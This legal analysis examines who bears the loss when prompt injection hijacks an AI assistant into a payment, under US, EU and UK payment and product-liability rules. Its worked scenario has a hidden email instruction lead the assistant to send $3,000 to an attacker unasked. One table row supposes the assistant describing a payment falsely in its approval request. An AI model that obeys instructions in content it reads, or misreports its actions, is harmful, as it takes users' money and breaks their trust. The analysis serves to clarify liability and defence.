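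The US federal rule Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. A hijacked payment fits this definition if the attacker counts as the person who initiated it, but if the assistant is simply the consumer's tool, the bank can argue that the consumer initiated it.

The rule also has an exception for transfers made by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, such as a card and its code. A bank might try to apply this exception when a consumer has connected an account to an assistant. But if the assistant is not a person, the bank would have to argue that the assistant's vendor received the access and made the payment. Under Regulation E, carelessness does not increase a consumer's share of the loss, so a consumer should not lose the refund merely for choosing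 a risky assistant.

Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a business customer usually bears the loss from a fraudulent payment order if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure they had both agreed to. The customer can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the fraud did not come through the customer's staff, systems or information. A company whose agent was hijacked would probably struggle to prove this.

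The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires the payer's consent for each payment. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank cannot rely only on a record that somebody used the right login. It generally has to refund unauthorised payments quickly unless it suspects the customer of fraud. Customers can lose this protection through gross negligence, and a bank might argue that this includes connecting an unrestricted assistant to an account. Most online payments also require a separate approval tied to the amount and the recipient, so an assistant that cannot give this approval cannot complete the payment alone.

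The UK has separate rules for people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving institutions splitting the cost. These rules were written for cases where the fraudster deceived the customer. If the attacker deceived only the software, the customer would do better to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

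### European product rules and a US proposal

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can consider cybersecurity when deciding whether a product is defective, and the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm.

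The directive would help little with a stolen payment because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use for professional purposes. A person whose hijacked agent deleted the family photographs might have a claim, but someone whose agent sent their savings to a thief would have to rely on other law. Companies cannot claim under the directive.

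The main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to sell products with a secure default configuration and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The requirement for secure defaults should weaken the argument that an agent with unsafe defaults is merely working as designed, although regulators still have to decide what "secure" means for an agent. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an initial warning within 24 hours. The Act covers products such as an agent installed on a laptop, but it may not cover a service that runs entirely in the cloud.

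The draft US SAFE AI Act would go further on compensation by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in "The strongest AI bills yet" in December 2026. A developer does not intend a hijacked payment, but the user who loses the money may not count as a third party, and the developer could argue that the attacker intended the action. The final wording would have to settle both points.

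| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Applied to a hijacked agent? |
|---|---|---|
| US hacking law, as read in Amazon v. Perplexity | Law; the case continues | No: the agent was doing what its users wanted |
| US agency and electronic transaction rules | Law | No known ruling |
| UN model law on automated contracting | A model for countries to adopt | No known ruling |
| US, EU and UK payment rules | Law | No known ruling |
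| EU Product Liability Directive | Law; covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law; reporting duties apply, main duties from December 2027 | No known enforcement |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No |

### One payment and the parties to it

Suppose a consumer in the US connects an AI assistant to an email account and a bank account, and asks it to summarise the week's messages. One message contains a hidden instruction to pay $3,000 to an account an attacker controls. The assistant sends the payment without asking the consumer, who reports it to the bank the next day.

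The attacker is responsible for the whole loss but has disappeared. The consumer's best option is to ask the bank for a refund under Regulation E. The consumer has a strong argument that the attacker initiated the payment without authority, because the consumer asked only for a summary and received no benefit. The bank can reply that the order came from software the consumer had connected to the account. The consumer seems to have the better case, because connecting an assistant does not authorise a stranger to use it, but no court has settled the point.

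If the bank refunds the money, it has a reason to pursue the assistant's vendor. The consumer might also do so if the bank refuses. Either would have to show what the vendor should have done differently, and the vendor's own publications could help. Kotsovinos and Flynn, for example, set out the principles that Google's agents should have clearly defined human controllers, limited powers, and actions that people can observe. If a vendor publishes such principles and then lets text in an email trigger a payment without approval, a claimant can compare the vendor's conduct with them. However, such principles are not contractual promises, and many customers have accepted terms that limit the vendor's liability.

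The supplier of the email connector has a good defence if it delivered the message accurately, because that is all it agreed to do. The email provider has a similar defence unless it ignored clear signs of fraud.

Small changes in the facts can shift the loss.

| If, instead... | Responsibility moves towards | Because |
|---|---|---|
| The user had asked the assistant to pay every bill in the inbox | The user | The bank can say that the user delegated payments of this kind |
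| The user had approved the payment after seeing the real amount and recipient | The user | The payment looks like one the user authorised |
| The assistant had described the payment falsely in its approval request | The vendor | The user had no fair chance to refuse |
| The user had turned off an approval step that was on by default | The user, in a claim against the vendor | The vendor supplied a safeguard that would have helped |
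| The vendor had known of the same attack for months and done nothing | The vendor | It is harder to call its conduct reasonable |
| The email connector had contained hostile code | The connector's supplier | It delivered a compromised product |
| The bank had skipped a check that it normally makes on new recipients | The bank | Its own control failed |
| The money had come from a company account | The company | Business customers have weaker rights to a refund |

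The false approval request is the hardest of these variations. It strengthens a claim against the vendor, but it may weaken the claim against the bank, because the consumer did approve a payment. In the UK, however, it could help the consumer, since the attacker would have deceived a person and the reimbursement rules might apply.

If malware rather than an email had started the assistant, the consumer's claim against the bank would probably be easier, because a criminal would have issued the order directly. The claim against the vendor would be harder, because the vendor could say that an intruder with that much access might have emptied the account anyway. The consumer would need to show that the assistant held a login the malware could not have reached without it.

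Each of these arguments depends on what the assistant read, what it asked and who approved the payment. The vendor often has the only full record, so a consumer who suspects a hijacking should ask the vendor to preserve it before it is routinely deleted.
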